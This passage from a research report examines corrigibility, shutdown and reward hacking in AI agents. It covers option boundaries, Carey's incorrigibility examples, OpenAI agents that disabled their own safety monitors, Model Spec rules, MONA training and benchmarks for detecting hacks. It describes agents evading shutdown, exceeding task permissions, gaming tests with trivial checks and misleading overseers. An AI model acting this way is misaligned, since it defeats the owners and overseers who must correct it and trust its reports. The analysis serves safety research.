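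This is strong evidence that good performance does not show that an agent's options are meaningful. It is less clear how far the result extends. Liu and Jing studied option-critic in small mazes. They repeated parts of the work with neural networks, but the networks were small and the agents moved through the same floor plan. They call the deliberation cost and the termination critic stopgaps, but leave open whether either can be shown to help, because both change what the agent is trained to maximise. A boundary between options could also describe behaviour accurately without improving the score.

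### Other ways to find options

Researchers have proposed many other criteria. Some methods search for bottlenecks, states such as doorways that connect different parts of an environment. Others search for options that lead to clearly different outcomes, or that end where another option can begin. Some extract repeated patterns from recordings of past behaviour, and newer ones use language models, for example to write the code for an option's reward.

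These criteria may place boundaries differently. A robot that leaves a room to fetch a cup passes a bottleneck at the door, but a person describing its work might put the only boundary at the cup. Klissarov and colleagues say it is still unclear what counts as good structure. They organise the field by what options are for, including exploring, learning which decisions led to a reward, and reusing skills in new tasks. They also list interpretability, but note that not every method produces behaviour people can follow. They compare options to the abstractions in a computer program, which can reveal the broader picture but also hide important details. An option called "tidy up the server" could hide a deletion in the same way.

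### Extended actions inside sequence models

The best evidence that learned boundaries can be real comes from models that predict behaviour. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained autoregressive models, which predict each item in a sequence from the earlier ones, as language models do. The training data were records of agents visiting coloured locations in a set order. The agents either moved around a grid or controlled a simulated four-legged robot. The records showed what the agents observed and did at each step, but not which location they were heading for.

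Kobayashi and colleagues first checked whether the models had worked out the agents' destinations. In the grid, a simple classifier could read the current subgoal from the model's internal activity, and it became more confident as the agent moved closer. They then froze the model and trained a second network, the metacontroller, to steer that activity. At each step a gate β, between 0 and 1, mixes the previous instruction with a newly proposed one:

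new instruction = β × proposal + (1 − β) × previous instruction

The gate continues the current extended action when its value is near 0 and starts another when it is near 1. Although nothing in the training directly penalised switching, the gate stayed near 0 most of the time and jumped towards 1 when the agent changed its subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues describe the match between the gate's switches and the subgoal changes as "essentially perfect".

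The boundaries also helped the agent learn. In new tasks with longer sequences of subgoals and a reward only at the end, an agent that chose among the extended actions reached a high success rate. A version whose gate switched at every step was still failing after a million training runs. Liu and Jing found the opposite for option-critic. One likely reason is that the metacontroller learned its boundaries by predicting purposeful behaviour, while option-critic learned them by maximising reward.

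But even these boundaries depended on the training method. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the model and the metacontroller together instead of freezing the model first, the gate usually switched once at the beginning and never again. A judge would then see a journey to several locations as a single option. The match also required a suitable limit on how much information the metacontroller could pass to the model. The researchers had built the tasks from subgoals, so they could check the boundaries against a correct answer, but a judge of a software agent's work may have no such answer. The metacontroller also had access to the rest of each recorded run while it learned, and a boundary that is obvious in hindsight may not have been a point at which the agent made a choice.

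Sometimes the boundaries between options have nothing to do with the task. In *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Shen and Henderson (2026) applied option-critic to a language model made of many small networks called experts, only a few of which are active for each token (a word or part of a word). The computer has to keep the experts it needs in fast memory, and changing them takes time, so Shen and Henderson treated each set of available experts as an option and added a penalty, called a deliberation cost, for changing the set.

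In the model gpt-oss-20b, this reduced the switch rate from over 50% of tokens to below 5%, or even below 1% with a different switching penalty, while keeping up to 90% of the original accuracy. At a 5% switch rate, an option lasts about 20 tokens on average, and at 1% it lasts about 100. A judge who counted these options as decisions would find about 50 in a thousand-token answer at 5% and 10 at 1%. The count would also differ between layers, because each layer has its own controller and changes its experts at different times. These options fit the formal definition, but they are units of memory management, and we can infer little from them about what the model is trying to do.

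### A safety measure defined on options

Some researchers have already attached a safety measure to learned options. In 2018 Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, in *Safe Option-Critic*, defined a safe option as one whose results are predictable. They used the temporal-difference error δ, the gap between the value an agent expected and the value it estimates one step later. Their measure of an option's "controllability" in a state is

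C(s, o) = −E[δ²]

so larger surprises mean lower controllability. The agent maximises its expected reward plus ψ × C, where ψ sets how much predictability matters. The measure applies only to the option with which a run begins, in its starting state, and it does not change how the agent learns where to end its options.

Jain and colleagues tested the measure in a four-room grid with a patch of ice. Ordinary cells gave no reward, while icy cells gave a random reward between −15 and 15 that averaged zero. Over 200 trials, agents trained with the measure had more consistent returns than ordinary option-critic agents and visited the ice less often. The measure also raised average scores in three Atari games at the best setting of ψ, though larger settings could make agents too cautious. In Q*bert, the average score fell from 16,881 without the measure to 298 with ψ = 0.25.

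None of these tests involved a stop request or an instruction, and predictability can conflict with shutdownability. Suppose an option's first step pays 1 unless an operator interrupts it, which happens 5% of the time. An agent that has learned the correct value expects 0.95, and its average squared error is

0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475.

If the agent could disable the stop button, the error would fall to zero and its controllability would improve. This is the report's own example, but it shows why a measure called "safe" for options can't replace a test of corrigibility.

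### How a training setting can change a verdict

A deliberation cost can change a verdict on the database migration even if the agent's commands stay the same. This example is also the report's own. Suppose that during training, noise makes the switch-over option's advantage average −0.015 just after command 6, when the application is offline. With a cost of 0.01, the agent learns to end the option there, but with a cost of 0.02 it learns to continue to command 8. After training, both agents prefer to finish the switch-over, so the agent trained with the lower cost chooses the same option again after command 6.

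If the owner sends a stop request at that moment, both agents run commands 7 and 8 and then halt. Under the earlier rule, which allows an agent only to halt after a request, the first agent fails because it chose to continue, and the second passes because it had no decision point until after command 8. The owner gets the same result from both agents, and their training differed only in whether the penalty was 0.01 or 0.02.

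The second agent is not more corrigible, because its developer has removed its opportunity to respond. A developer who wanted a better record could raise the cost further until almost no decision points were left. A judge who uses learned options should therefore accept a pass rate counted in options only if it comes with the termination rule and the training settings.

The termination rule is still useful evidence because, under call-and-return execution, it determines when the agent can change course. It can therefore show whether a late response was a refusal or a delay built into the agent. A judge needs further evidence to treat the point where an option terminates as the end of a subtask. One test is to retrain the agent with different seeds and switching costs and see whether the option still terminates at the same point. Another is to check, as Kobayashi and colleagues did, whether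 the agent's internal activity shows a change of goal there.

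## Does obeying each instruction mean obeying the task, and the reverse?

However an agent's options are divided, the instructions people give it may not match those divisions. The shop's owner might ask for the whole database migration in one sentence, forbid an outage at certain hours, or dictate the commands one at a time. Someone judging whether the agent complied may therefore have to compare an instruction given at one level of detail with conduct at another.

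Suppose the owner dictates the commands but forgets command 4, which copies the access rights. The agent carries out all eleven commands it receives, and afterwards the staff can't open the new table. It has obeyed every instruction, but the task has failed. Now suppose the owner asks for the migration and adds that the shop must stay online until 6 p.m. An agent that takes the shop offline at noon and completes the migration correctly has done the task but disobeyed an instruction.

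Some notation, which is this report's own, helps to show what the two directions have in common. Let φ be the rule that turns a run of steps τ into a description in some vocabulary. An instruction I accepts some descriptions and rejects others, and the agent complies if

φ(τ) ∈ I.

Many different runs usually share one description, such as "moved the table". Runs with the same description get the same verdict, even if the owner would accept one and object to another. The choice of φ therefore limits which kinds of disobedience a judge can detect.

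### One label for two actions

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which φ hides disobedience completely. The example involves agents that learn what a person values from that person's choices and instructions. Earlier researchers had proposed a safeguard for such agents, called policy mixing. For the first B steps, the agent does whatever the person proposes. It then checks how accurately its model predicted those proposals. If the predictions were good, the agent acts on its own estimates from then on. Otherwise, it defers to the person permanently.

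In Carey's example, the person chooses at every step between a better action a⁺ and a worse action a⁻, and the world then returns to its starting state. The agent's model represents both as a single action, a. Whenever the agent decides to perform a, it performs a⁻. The person keeps choosing a⁺, which the agent sees as a, the action it predicted. The agent therefore passes the check with perfect accuracy and then performs a⁻ indefinitely.

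If the person asks for a⁺ another hundred times, the agent carries out none of these requests but can still record a hundred matches. Because φ(a⁺) = φ(a⁻) = a, an obedient agent and a disobedient one produce identical records in this vocabulary, however long they run. Carey points out that if a⁺ is the act of shutting down, a harmful agent could permanently ignore instructions to shut down.

A log of options can hide disobedience in the same way as the merged actions of Carey's agent, even though an option groups successive steps and Carey's agent merges two alternatives available at the same moment. Suppose the owner wants the agent to archive the old table before deleting it, but the log entry is "deleted the old table" whether or not the agent made an archive. An agent that grades itself from this log gets a perfect score even when it skips the archive.

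The judge therefore needs a vocabulary of actions that captures at least the distinctions in the instruction. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that watches for shutdown commands and can override the agent's actions. People could verify its code, and it should work even if the designer has misspecified the agent's set of actions. Such a module would preserve the distinction between halting and carrying on, but not the one between archiving a table and deleting it.

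### Obeying every order that arrives

A shutdown module also fails if the agent can avoid situations where people can use it. Carey shows this with a series of small games. In simplified form, the agent can take a safe action worth 1 to the person, or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has flipped a sign in the agent's reward function, so that it values the risky action at 2 or 54. A faulty agent therefore takes the risky action whatever the person advises.

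As a result, the person loses 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average by 2.5. No game is worth more than 2, so the person expects to lose overall. Carey then adds a step where the person can order the agent to shut down, which is worth 0.

| Type of agent | What a faulty agent does | Expected value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Decides for itself whether to shut down | Ignores the order | Negative, whatever the person orders |
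| Always shuts down when told | Shuts down | 0.9, with suitable orders |
| Always shuts down when told, but can go around the point where people can tell it | Goes around | Negative, whatever the person orders |

The person gets 0.9 on average by advising the safe action and then ordering a shutdown if the agent reaches the point where it can be shut down. In 90% of games the agent is sound, so it takes the advice and earns 1, and in the rest it is faulty, so it shuts down and earns 0.

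The agent in the last row never disobeys a shutdown order because it never receives one, so a judge who checks its response to each order finds nothing wrong. The fault is in the route it chose beforehand, and the judge has to look at a longer stretch of behaviour to see it.

### Permission for a task

The opposite mistake is to treat permission for a task as permission for every step towards it. Someone who asks for a task normally accepts at least one way of doing it, but not necessarily every way.

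For example, suppose the new server is almost full when the owner asks the agent to copy the table. The agent could compress some files, delete last month's backups or report the problem. It might reason that it may delete the backups because the owner wants the table copied and copying needs space. But the owner only gave permission to copy the table. If every available method requires something the owner hasn't allowed, the agent should ask the owner.

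In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring. The first explanation would mean that they misjudged what they were permitted to do, and the second that they resisted oversight. Finishing the task would not show which explanation is correct.

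In a long task, the agent may also lose track of limits set at the start. OpenAI found that its models were worse at retaining instructions over long runs, and that training them to retain instructions produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint, and that can pause the session and alert the user. Reviewing the whole trajectory makes sense because a command late in the task may violate an instruction given before the task began.

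An agent could instead ask before every command, but this protects the owner only if the owner reads the requests. The following calculation is this report's own. Suppose the agent makes n requests, and the owner has time to examine m of them and approves the rest unread. If exactly one request is harmful and it is equally likely to be any of them, the owner examines it with probability

m/n.

If there are twelve commands and the owner has time to examine three, this probability is m/n = 3/12, or 25%. If the agent asks once per option instead, the owner can examine all three requests, but will notice the problem only if the option's description reveals it. If the probability of that is v, asking once per option is safer whenever v is greater than m/n.

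For an owner who wants to keep the old table, v is close to 1 if the description is "delete the old table", which is clear, but much lower if it is "tidy up the server". For a job of 400 commands, m/n falls below 1%, so even a mediocre description of each option protects the owner better than a request before every command. This comparison assumes that the owner can't tell at a glance which commands matter.

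### Assessing whole plans

One theoretical response is for the agent to assess whole plans, including their effect on people's control. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes describes an agent that makes paperclips. The agent gives each plan, or course of action over time, one score for how well it fits the idea that there will ultimately be lots of paperclips and another for how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". It then chooses a plan that scores well on both.

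The word "remain" matters because people might lose control now and regain it much later, and the final state could be the same as if they had kept it throughout. An agent that cares only about final states can't distinguish the two cases. Byrnes argues that being able to turn an agent off doesn't depend only on final states, and that an agent can care, as people do, about what happens along the way as well as about results. If the migration agent cared about both, it would have a reason to reject the plan to delete the old table before the review, even though it had permission for each command.

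The agent's choice of plan depends largely on how it combines the two scores. Byrnes leaves this open and mentions a weighted average as one possibility. In our own example, a plan that scores 6 for paperclips and 10 for control averages 8. If paperclip scores have no upper limit, a plan that scores 100 for paperclips and 0 for control averages 50, so the agent would prefer it. Capping both scores at 10 lowers that plan's average to 5. But a plan that scores 10 for paperclips and 7 for control would still average 8.5, so the agent would trade some control for more paperclips. A minimum control score would prevent this, much as Nayebi's priorities stop success at the task from making up for a safety failure.

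Byrnes considers several objections:

- The agent's concept of control might break down in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes suggests that the agent could detect such plans and either mark them down or ask a person, but calls this a hard, open question.
- The agent might modify itself so that people could no longer correct it. A plan to do so would score badly for control, but this doesn't stop an agent from doing it by accident.
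- An agent that cared only about paperclips would make more of them. Byrnes accepts this as an unavoidable cost of caring about anything else.

One commenter on the post objects that the proposal is too abstract, and asks for a simple toy environment in which "the humans remain in control" is a mathematical function. The request is reasonable, because the safety of the whole scheme depends on that function. Another commenter points out that earlier formal work already let agents care about more than final states. Soares and colleagues, for example, defined their utility function over an action, an observation and a second action. Caring about whole histories is therefore not enough, and the difficulty is in specifying what the agent should value within them.

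This report adds a further difficulty with the level of description, which is that agents often plan in options and work out the steps later. The software update that temporarily disables the off-switch, for example, might score well for control until the agent works out its steps. The agent would have to score the plan again whenever it filled in such details. Carey's problem can also recur in the scoring. If the agent's concept of control doesn't distinguish between an owner who can reverse a change and one who has merely heard about it, the agent will give the same score to a plan that leads to either.

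### The agent as a tool

Another theoretical response compares a corrigible agent to a good tool. People usually make plans with gaps in them. The owner might decide to move the shop to a new server and leave "copy the table" as a subproblem for later, expecting that any reasonable solution will leave the rest of the plan intact. A good tool solves its subproblem and changes little else, and it does so reliably in many different plans. Most problems are easier to solve when people can see what is happening and correct it, so a good tool usually lets them do both.

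This gives a natural account of scope. If the agent copies the table by deleting backups that the owner needs elsewhere, it solves its own subproblem but disturbs the rest of the plan. The owner didn't have to forbid this explicitly, because the request was only for one part of a larger plan. The agent doesn't have to work out the owner's whole plan, as long as it avoids side effects that would upset most plans.

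The account depends on a shared understanding of which subproblems are separate and what counts as a side effect, and nobody has yet defined either precisely. One owner may see a brief outage as a normal part of switching over, while another sees it as damage. The comparison also leaves the user to divide a problem into parts that a tool can solve. This keeps people in charge, but it doesn't much help someone who doesn't yet know what they want.

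An agent that does only its assigned task, as a good tool would, may also do too little to be corrigible. Under Soares and colleagues' requirements, if the migration agent discovers a broken off-switch while copying the table, it must at least tell someone, even though the switch has nothing to do with copying.

### Developers' rules on scope and stopping

AI developers also try to settle these questions in written rules. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that models should fill in the details of incomplete instructions themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. It revised the Model Spec that October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* adds that models need good judgment where their instructions give no guidance, but should remain faithful to human intent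 and oversight.

A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), describes new rules that give each principle a level of authority. No instruction in a conversation can override a root-level principle, but a user can explicitly set aside a user-level one. Cooperation with oversight is at the root level and requires models to accept monitoring, correction and shutdown by authorised people, and to obey instructions to pause or abandon a task. The principle on side effects is at the user level. A model needs explicit, specific permission before it imposes a much larger burden on the user than the request implies, or harms other people beyond what social norms allow.

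Under these rules, permission for a task can't include permission to evade monitoring, because no user has the authority to give it. The task can include ordinary side effects, such as a short outage during a switch-over, but deleting the owner's backups would probably need separate approval. If an authorised person orders a pause in the middle of an option, obeying it ranks above controlling side effects, so the agent shouldn't use the shop's outage as an excuse to finish the migration. It should report the outage, or use a fallback the owner has already approved.

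Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that models also must not use delegation or indirect action to get around a restriction. This matters when a judge checks commands one by one, because an agent can ask another agent to run a forbidden command without issuing it itself. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI moved the rule on side effects from the root level to the user level, though the change may make no practical difference.

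Under the revised document, models should also treat side effects as real even when a task appears to be a test, unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise. Mowshowitz finds it odd that this covers only side effects and suggests it should cover all effects. Another reason to cover all effects is that whether something counts as a side effect depends on the level at which the action is described. Losing the backups is a side effect of "copy the table", but it is the direct effect of the command that deletes them. A rule that covers only side effects could therefore apply to the option of copying the table but not to the step of deleting the backups.

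Instructions can also conflict because one covers a long period and the other a single moment. 日本時事新聞 reports an example in which a user has asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks it to order a lava cake. The model breaks the rules if it orders the cake at once or flatly refuses. It should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or the user would rather wait. One question is little trouble here, but an agent that met such a conflict every few commands would soon ask more questions than its user would read.

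OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Anthropic similarly warns that Claude may not always match *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. Anthropic wrote that document for its general-access models, and it doesn't fully fit some specialised ones. Anyone judging an agent by either document therefore has to establish which model the agent runs on, and still needs a record of its steps to find out whether it followed the rules.

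## Is reward hacking a property of single steps or of whole strategies?

Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable rewards leaves open whether a single step can be a hack. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reward hacks that take one step from those that need several, and proposes a training method that removes the incentive for the multi-step kind. Whether the method works on a given hack depends on how much behaviour the designer counts as one step.

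### Hacks with one step and hacks with several

A single-step hack is an undesired action that receives a high reward. For example, a chatbot may agree with whatever its users believe because they rate such answers highly. In a multi-step hack, the agent achieves a high total reward by following an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for that total.

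Both kinds of reward hacking could occur in the database migration, to give an example of this report's own. Suppose the agent earns a reward if the two tables have the same number of rows, but a few damaged rows won't copy. If the agent reports the counts itself, it can falsely report that they are equal, which is a single-step hack. If a separate program counts the rows, the agent can delete the damaged rows from the old table and then copy the rest. This hack needs both steps, because deleting alone leaves the new table empty and copying alone leaves it a few rows short.

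Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when a reward arrives or when the environment responds in a way the agent could take into account. An agent takes one step if it writes a thousand lines of code before anything responds, but ten if it runs ten short commands and can read each result. The researchers suspect that a series of steps is harder to evaluate than one step of similar length because it can branch after each response. Early steps can also undermine the checks on later ones, or lead to situations that no person has seen before.

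### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the action with the highest expected total of present and future rewards. This is how it discovers that a step which earns nothing now can set up a payment later, whether or not it deserves the payment. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", cuts this connection. At each step, the agent learns to maximise only

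rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and rᴬ is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may be a person, a group of people or another model. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer. In theory, this restriction need not reduce performance, because an agent that looks one step ahead still finds the best possible policy if the approval equals the true value of continuing with that policy.

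The overseer has to give approval without observing what the action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tested approval based on outcomes instead. They had a frozen model, one that no longer learns, finish the task after the agent's first step, and used the result as the approval for that step. Multi-step hacking returned because the agent learned to set up hacks that the frozen model would complete.

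An agent has an incentive to control something if controlling it could raise the reward that the agent is learning to maximise. The MONA paper also proves that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action and the reward and approval it receives at that step. A MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step, but not by preparing to mislead the overseer later.

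### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for a program described in words. A fixed copy of the model scored these tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The agent then wrote the program and was rewarded for the share of its own tests that the program passed. It could therefore cheat by writing tests that were correct but too easy.

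Farquhar and colleagues ran ordinary training and MONA with ten random seeds each and gave both the same rewards. The only difference was that under ordinary training, the reward for the program also affected what the agent learned about writing tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating heavily. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Ordinary agents earned more reward during training, but their programs did worse on tests that the agents had not written.

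The reward for the tests did not favour broad tests over easy ones, so the MONA agent's better tests probably came from habits the model already had, which training did not discourage. A model that started out writing easy tests might have kept doing so. The researchers had also prompted the model to be a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve, and they believe this affected its learning in subtle ways.

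In a second two-step experiment, on loan applications, ordinary training again produced a multi-step hack and MONA did not.

The third experiment allows longer strategies. An agent in a four-by-four grid has to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the run when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, and a run lasts at most 50 steps. The agent can hack the reward by using a box to block the camera's view and then pushing both boxes in. This earns at least 1.5 points, while a single box always earns less than 1, so an agent that maximises its total over the whole run will hack the reward whenever it can.

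Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the intended behaviour and varied how many steps ahead the agents were trained to look. Agents trained to look one step ahead did not learn the hack, and longer horizons made it more common. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, at some horizons they did the task without cheating. When the hack was more complex and required two or three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were still safe. An agent that always cheated at the start of MONA training learned to stop.

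A search found one attempt at replication. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used the same grid and reports a hacking rate of 91.5% under ordinary training and 0.0% under MONA. Both figures come from results that the original team had released, so they are not independent evidence. In new pilot experiments, Heath replaced the perfect approval with approval from models that had learned to predict intended and cheating behaviour. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. It had trained for 1,536 steps, while the original agents trained for about a million. Because it had barely learned the task, it had little chance to learn the hack, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval prevents hacking.

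### When two steps become one

The following argument is this report's own. Suppose a designer asks the model to write the tests and the program in a single reply, and pays both rewards at the end. Nothing responds in between, so the whole reply is one step under the definition in the MONA paper. The model can write exactly the same easy tests and the same useless program as before. But the hack now has only one step, so MONA no longer removes the incentive for it. Invented rewards show why:

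| | Broad tests, honest program | Easy tests, useless program |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward for the program | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Total | 0.7 | 1.1 |

When the task is split into two steps, the MONA agent gets 0.1 for writing the tests whether or not they are easy, so it has no reason to write easy ones. When the task is a single step, cheating earns 1.1 instead of 0.7, so the agent learns to cheat, as an ordinary agent does. If an option of k steps counts as one action, its immediate reward includes the rewards from all k, so an agent that looks one option ahead is optimising over k steps. If one option covers the whole run, the training is ordinary reinforcement learning with some approval added.

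Smaller steps can turn a single-step hack into a multi-step one. Farquhar and colleagues mention a single-step hack from their coding experiment, in which the program checks which test it is facing and returns the expected answer. If the agent had to write this program one line at a time, with the overseer approving each line, the hack would take many steps, because no single line would pass all the tests. The agent could then no longer learn the hack from the final reward, but only from an overseer who saw some use in a line that handles one particular input.

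Changing what counts as one action changes how many steps a hack takes and whether short-sighted training discourages it, but not whether the behavior is a hack. An agent that earns full marks for a program that can't sort hasn't done what the designer wanted, whether it writes one reply or two.

With options, the steps in the paper's definition can also differ from the units the designer rewards, though the two coincide in the experiments. An option for writing and debugging a program may contain dozens of commands, and the agent can read the result of each one. By the paper's definition each command is a step, so a hack spread across them is a multi-step hack. But if the designer rewards the option as a whole and trains all its commands on that reward, MONA doesn't protect against the hack, because the incentive depends on how far back in time training carries a reward, regardless of what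 the designer calls a step.

In the comments below Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post *MONA*, Shah similarly emphasizes time, describing the paper's main focus as not carrying rewards back to earlier steps. Shah also advises against treating each click of a computer-using agent as a step, and suggests that a step might include about 100 such actions. If the agent can see the screen change between clicks, one of these steps would contain up to 100 steps by the paper's definition.

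Farquhar and colleagues measure how much a strategy depends on coordination between steps by letting the agent take the first step and giving the second to a frozen model. If the frozen model gets almost as much reward as the agent would have, the strategy depends little on coordination. In their test, ordinary training first produced a hack that needed little coordination and later one that got more reward and needed much more coordination. An agent's hack can therefore change from nearly single-step to multi-step during training. A high score on this measure does not show that an agent is cheating, because the honest MONA agent also scored high after learning to do the second step well.

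### How long should a step be?

One advantage of longer steps is that the overseer sees more at once. An overseer who reads only ten correct tests for a sorting program may find nothing wrong, but if the same step includes the program and it returns its input unchanged, the overseer can see that it doesn't sort anything. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to make the step "the largest unit that they can evaluate accurately", while keeping it safely shorter than the agent would need to do unacceptable harm in a single step. This might allow long steps for a weak agent, but the limit could be very short for one far more capable than people, and nobody knows how short.

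Some harm takes only one command, whatever step size the designer chooses. In the migration, command 11 deletes the old table by itself, so dividing the work into smaller steps can't make that deletion safer. The overseer has to judge that command correctly the first time, or the owner has to restrict it separately.

Designers can also keep the steps short and let the agent look several of them ahead. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues propose for this, the agent maximises

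E[r(0) + γr(1) + … + γᴹr(M) + A(M + 1)]

where r(j) is the immediate reward j steps from now and A(M + 1) is the overseer's approval of the step after the last one counted. With ordinary discounting, distant rewards count for less and less but never for nothing. Here, rewards beyond the horizon M don't count at all. Because M is a number of steps, its meaning changes with the unit. With M = 2, the formula counts the rewards from three steps. In the migration, that means three commands if the steps are commands, but the entire job if they are options.

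A shorter horizon is usually safer, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues construct an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the choice that looks better after two steps turns out badly later. A short-sighted agent can also learn a multi-step hack if the first part happens to pay off for another reason. They consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks, but because of it they cannot prove that MONA rules out any particular class of hacks.

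### Ngo's case against short-sighted training

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that short-sighted training has no clear safety benefit and a serious drawback, which is that the overseer has to predict how well an action will turn out. A designer can train a Go program on its results just by recognising a win, but an overseer who approves each move would have to understand why the move is good.

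Farquhar and colleagues accept much of this. Their example is move 37 of the program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. They did not recommend the method for the systems of 2025, preferring better monitoring. They intend it for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate, where avoiding harmful moves may be worth losing some brilliant ones.

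Ngo also points out that approval and reward are mathematically interchangeable. For any approval function A(s, a), we can define the reward

R = A(s, a) − γ × the highest A(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state. An ordinary agent that learns to maximise the total of R ends up valuing each action at exactly A(s, a). Every short-sighted training set-up therefore has a far-sighted counterpart that favours the same behaviour. If the approval happened to equal the long-run value of a flawed reward, a MONA agent would learn the same hacks as an ordinary one.

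This is correct, but it requires the overseer's approval to already account for the reward from the hack. An overseer who has never thought of blocking the camera has no reason to approve of pushing a box in front of it. Under ordinary training, the agent can discover without the overseer's help that the hack increases its reward. The equivalence shows that approval can be as bad as a flawed reward, but not that it usually will be.

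A more troubling objection is that the agent could manipulate its overseer. Ngo imagines an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book. If the overseer can predict the book in detail, the propaganda may sway them, but otherwise they may be unable to teach the agent to write a good novel. The objection is strongest when the overseer relies on detailed simulations of what the agent will do next. Farquhar and colleagues also rank such simulations among the less safe sources of approval, below an overseer's own prediction of whether an action will help. But on tasks where only a detailed simulation is accurate enough, they would have to give up either safety or performance.

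An agent given short-sighted training might still acquire long-term goals in some other way and choose a step that commits its later selves to pursuing them. Farquhar and colleagues call this a reasonable concern but don't think it will necessarily happen. They argue that the training gives the agent no incentive to do it, and that variants of reinforcement learning allow finer control over how an agent relates to its future selves than we have with humans. Long options under call-and-return execution would make such a commitment easier.

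### Detecting hacks in steps and in whole runs

Removing the incentive for long hacks doesn't help with short ones, or with agents that have already learned to cheat, so designers also need to detect hacks. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied hack detection in agents that do machine-learning research. They observe that hacks tend to look like ordinary progress when examined one action at a time. They also argue that a judge can't tell from the final score whether the agent earned it honestly, and needs to see the whole trajectory.

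The HackBench test contains 169 runs with hacks. In 41 of these, the agents cheated on their own, and in the other 128, the researchers used a language model to insert hacks into existing runs. The median run has 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack. Language models read each full run and had to identify the hacking commands. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of hacking commands it found with the share of commands it flagged that were hacks.

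A hack can be a single command that a judge can recognise only from a long record. For example, a command that adds a file to the training data looks harmless unless the judge remembers, from two hundred commands earlier, that the file contains the test answers. HackBench doesn't measure how often the models would accuse an honest agent, because every run in it contains a hack.

In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents worked on machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, and two language-model judges checked their runs for reward hacking. The judges agreed that 681 runs contained a hack. In 409 of these, at least one judge considered the hack directly visible in the agent's submission, so reading the whole run is not always necessary. But the steps the judges cited as evidence covered a median of 31.2% of the run. In the benchmark's "no-signal" task, the judges agreed on 41 hacks, all identified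 from evidence in the run rather than from directly visible code, and the cited steps covered a median of 52.3%.

Some of this evidence was in how often agents repeated a step. Agents that cheated tended to mark more of their experiments "keep" because of a good visible score. If we compare a cheating run with an honest run under the same conditions, the cheating run has more of these marks about 76% of the time. Keeping one promising result is normal research, so a judge who saw only that step would have no reason to object.

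Even the record of a whole run may not be enough to tell whether an agent hacked its reward. *BenchShield* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model had to make this judgment from the task, the agent's trajectory and the outcome. It was right 36.4% of the time, worse than a coin toss. On a majority vote over three attempts, it missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. The trajectory shows what the agent attempted, but a judge also needs the grader's code to know which attempts could affect the score, and the outcome records to know whether one did. For instance, an agent might edit a grading file but gain nothing because the evaluation uses a different copy.

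The results from HackBench and *BenchShield* are hard to compare because the HackBench models had to locate a hack in runs that all contained one, while the *BenchShield* model had to decide whether there was a hack at all. A search found no study that gave the same judge isolated steps and then whole runs from the same agents, so it remains unclear how much seeing the whole run helps.

Whole runs may give better evidence of hacking than single steps, but training on that evidence is risky. An overseer could wait until a run ends, then approve or disapprove of each step based on the result. This would make approval more accurate when the overseer understands what happened. But if a series of steps misled the overseer about the result, the overseer would approve of all of them, and the agent would again have a reason to learn multi-step hacks. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against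 a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the behaviour the monitor misses survives. A designer who uses MONA should therefore base approval on predictions about each step, and review whole runs only to decide whether to deploy the agent.

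## What do shutdown tests of language-model agents show?

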